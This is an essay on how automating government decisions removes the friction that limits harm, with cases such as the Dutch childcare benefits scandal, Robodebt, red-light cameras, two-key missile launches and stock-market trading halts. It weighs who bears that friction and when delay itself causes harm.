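The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the limits of relying on staff. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, mostly in the 2010s. A program scored applications for risk, and officials reviewed the ones with high scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials got no explanation for the high scores. Officials also read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small error, such as an unpaid contribution, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019.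 The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Reviewing each file may have slowed the authority down, but it did little to protect parents when officials didn't know the reason for a score and believed the law left them no choice.

### When an action becomes cheap

In *Levels of Friction*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a scale that runs from automatic, through legal but annoying, to physically impossible. He thinks friction is usually bad, but that some of it is "load bearing" because some systems work only as long as few people bother to do something they are entitled to do.

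Lawsuits are one of his examples. Suppose a landlord has 1,000 former tenants and could sue each for a $300 cleaning fee, with a 20% chance of winning. Each claim is worth $60 on average. If filing costs $500, the landlord sues nobody. If software cuts the cost to $5, he can expect to gain $55 per tenant, so he sues all 1,000, even though neither the law nor his character has changed. The court then has 1,000 more cases.

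Mowshowitz expects the courts to struggle with this, and expects legal rules that exist only on paper to start mattering. He reports that a similar problem already exists in software hiring, where so many people apply with AI that employers can no longer sensibly read applications sent through public portals. He recommends deliberately replacing the lost friction, preferably with a fee, because somebody receives the money, while wasted time benefits no one. But a fee is harder on the poor, so it would be a bad choice for benefit appeals.

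Reducing friction can also work against an agency. If software had let every Robodebt recipient lodge a sound appeal in five minutes, the department would have faced several hundred thousand appeals and had to defend its method much sooner.

### Laws that assume limited enforcement

Governments have long relied on the cost of enforcement without writing it into the law. *Perfect Enforcement Of Law* (Mulligan, 2008) asks when the state should limit technology that could enforce the law completely, such as red-light cameras and programs that search the web for illegal music files. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that lawmakers wrote many rules assuming that police would catch few offenders and excuse some of those they caught.

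In an earlier experiment, Hartzog and colleagues worked out what would happen if a computer continuously checked a driver's speed and issued tickets for speeding. A typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in an hour's commute, on a route that never had more than two police cars. At $100 each, 500 tickets would cost $50,000.

If cameras catch every speeder, the legislature can change the law to allow only one ticket per journey and cut the fine. This is a good answer for speeding, where most people agree on the purpose of the rule, but it works less well when the rule itself is unjust. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law*, argues that people often have to disobey an unfair law before anyone in power will reconsider it. In his milder example, many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed them. Full enforcement would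 have punished people under these laws until their repeal.

Enforcing a bad law more fully may not get it changed sooner, although someone could argue that lax enforcement keeps bad laws alive because so few people suffer from them. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* considers a fictional device that reports almost every criminal, and doubts that the device would improve the law. Robodebt gives a reason for that doubt. The department applied a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people, yet took more than four years to stop, partly because benefit recipients have little political power.

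Serious crime is a harder case. Stanford CIS (2010) noted that Rosa Parks would never get to the front of the bus if technology made the offence impossible, but also asked whether we would really decline to switch off murder if we could. We should switch it off, because the argument for imperfect enforcement applies to laws whose penalties assume that most offenders escape, or whose justice people still dispute, and laws against murder are neither. Thomas (2024) goes further, arguing that the state may have some duty to hold back even when a law is just and enforcement costs nothing, though he accepts that stronger reasons can override this duty.

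Existing limits on searches may not replace the lost friction. *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement* warns that the US government could soon detect and punish every offence without violating the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, because the new tools can find illegal material without revealing anything innocent.

Hartzog and colleagues propose conserving inefficiency. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and say that when the state automates one of these, it should keep or add human work in another. In Modesto, California, cameras photographed cars running red lights, but a police officer, Steve Silva, checked about 40 cases each morning and rejected around 20%, for reasons such as an unclear picture. Iowa City went further and banned automated traffic enforcement unless an officer saw the offence and issued the ticket on the spot.

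### Officials who can refuse

Human work also limits what a government can do on purpose. Suppose a minister secretly orders an agency to cut off benefits for everyone who attended a protest. If 500 caseworkers have to carry out the order and each has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is over 99.9%. If five engineers can do the job by changing a database query, that chance falls to about 10%.

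This calculation treats the leaks as independent, but they wouldn't be. Caseworkers share training, bosses and fears, much as employers who buy the same hiring software share its mistakes. If the whole office is frightened, 500 people may keep quiet as easily as five. Still, a government has to persuade more people when it needs more of them to carry out an order.

Refusal also has to come from someone the process can't continue without. The Robodebt commission complained of suppressed concerns and recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, but a caseworker can only complain about a debt, not hold it up, unless the department needs her approval.

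People who could refuse may not do so. In July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee after AI linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota. Vagle recounts in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that she spent more than five months in jails in both states before a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. Her arrest, detention and extradition each required officials to act, but for months none of them stopped the case.

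### Several keys, and automatic halts

Some institutions make sure that people can refuse to act. In American missile silos, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. This stops a rogue officer from launching alone, though it doesn't restrain the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

Suppose each officer would wrongly agree to a false order 1% of the time and wrongly reject a real one 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to agree cuts wrongful launches from 1 in 100 false orders to 1 in 10,000, but raises wrongful refusals from 5% to almost 10%. Requiring more than one person to agree therefore suits actions that are much worse to take by mistake than to omit by mistake. It prevents far fewer mistakes if both officers rely on the same faulty screen, or if the junior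 officer always agrees with the senior one.

Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices move too far, a form of friction that needs nobody's consent. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally stops the whole market for 15 minutes. Trading software can send orders too fast for people to review them one by one. In 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders when it had only 212 to fill, and the firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes.

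Even a short trading halt can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, an automatic rule paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, according to the regulators' report. But a badly designed halt can make a panic worse, because traders rush to sell before it begins. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and abandoned them within a week, after they closed the market early on two days.

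A benefit agency's software could likewise stop issuing debts whenever the weekly number exceeded twice the usual level, or whenever more than a tenth of decided appeals succeeded. It would stay stopped until a named official had investigated. Robodebt's planned increase was about fiftyfold, so such a rule would have stopped it almost immediately. The official could still have restarted it, but she would have had to put her name to that decision.

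### Discretion in the wrong hands

An official who can refuse an unjust order can also refuse a just one. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused marriage licences to same-sex couples after the US Supreme Court had ruled that they could marry. A police officer who can cancel a ticket can do it for a bribe, or only for people who look like him. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge these problems with discretion and cite the law professor Elizabeth Joh, who argues that automated traffic enforcement could remove many of the stops that police use as a pretext to look for other crimes. Black drivers, for example, might reasonably prefer cameras to police stops.

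One answer is to limit the amount of enforcement without letting officials choose whom to spare. If cameras catch 10,000 speeding drivers, a city could fine 500 of them by lottery, so that neither prejudice nor bribery would affect who is picked. The city would still need someone to hear excuses, such as that a man was driving his wife to hospital. The city could require that person to record a reason for each excuse accepted, and check whether some groups are excused more often.

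Davis's case suggests a second rule, that officials may refuse to impose a harm but may not refuse to provide what the law grants. Under this rule, a caseworker could decline to sign off on a doubtful debt but couldn't withhold a benefit from someone she disapproves of. The rule is imperfect because arrest also imposes a harm, so a police officer could refuse to arrest a violent husband and leave his wife in danger.

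### Who pays for the friction

Friction is hardest on people with little time or money. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, in *Administrative Burden* (2018), divide the burden into learning what a programme requires, complying with it, and the stress and stigma of dealing with it. A salaried office worker can phone an agency during the day, but a cleaner paid by the hour may lose wages to make the same call, and someone with depression may not call at all.

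This is a decisive objection to much of the friction that governments impose, but not to friction in general, because a government can choose who bears it. Suppose it takes a recipient five hours to find old payslips and an official one hour to demand the same records from an employer. If the agency sends 20,000 letters a week and leaves the work to recipients, they spend 100,000 hours on it and the agency spends almost none. If the agency does the work itself, it needs 20,000 hours a week, or more than 500 full-time staff. The agency should have been investigating only the cases where a debt was likely, and it would have to do so if it couldn't afford those staff.

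Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations would put more friction on the agency. It should not pursue a debt that the person is disputing unless the law expressly allows it. It should again have only six years to bring a claim, so that people don't have to account for the distant past. Departments that automate decisions should publish the rules in a form that independent experts can examine. Others would remove friction for recipients through plain language, a clear route to review and more face-to-face help. Services Australia, which took over the department's work, says it will implement the recommendations that apply to it.

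### When delay kills or rivals move first

Delay can do as much harm as a mistake. The US Government Accountability Office found that about 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on a disability-benefit appeal. Some would have lost their appeals, but others died without money they were entitled to. Many were already very ill, so delay didn't cause all of these deaths.

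Agencies can slow down actions that harm people and speed up those that help them. For example, an agency can pay a claim provisionally and check it afterwards, but wait before recovering a debt. Some fraudsters would keep the money, and the agency would have to decide how much of that loss it could tolerate. In an emergency, when either choice could kill someone, a doctor or commander may have to act at once, and the decision can be reviewed only afterwards.

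Competition is a harder objection to answer. A trading firm that pauses while others trade may lose money, and an army that waits for two signatures may lose a battle. Exchanges solve the problem for trading firms by halting everyone at once. Rival states have no comparable authority over them, so they would need an agreement and some way to verify compliance.

A state can sometimes gain time to decide without an agreement. A country with missile submarines that would survive a first strike doesn't have to launch on a warning that might be false, because it can still retaliate an hour later. A ship's crew with seconds to shoot down an incoming missile can't wait, so the case for requiring human approval there is very weak. Most official decisions don't involve a race against an adversary. Australia, for example, could have taken another month to check a student's payslips without giving any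 foreign rival an advantage.
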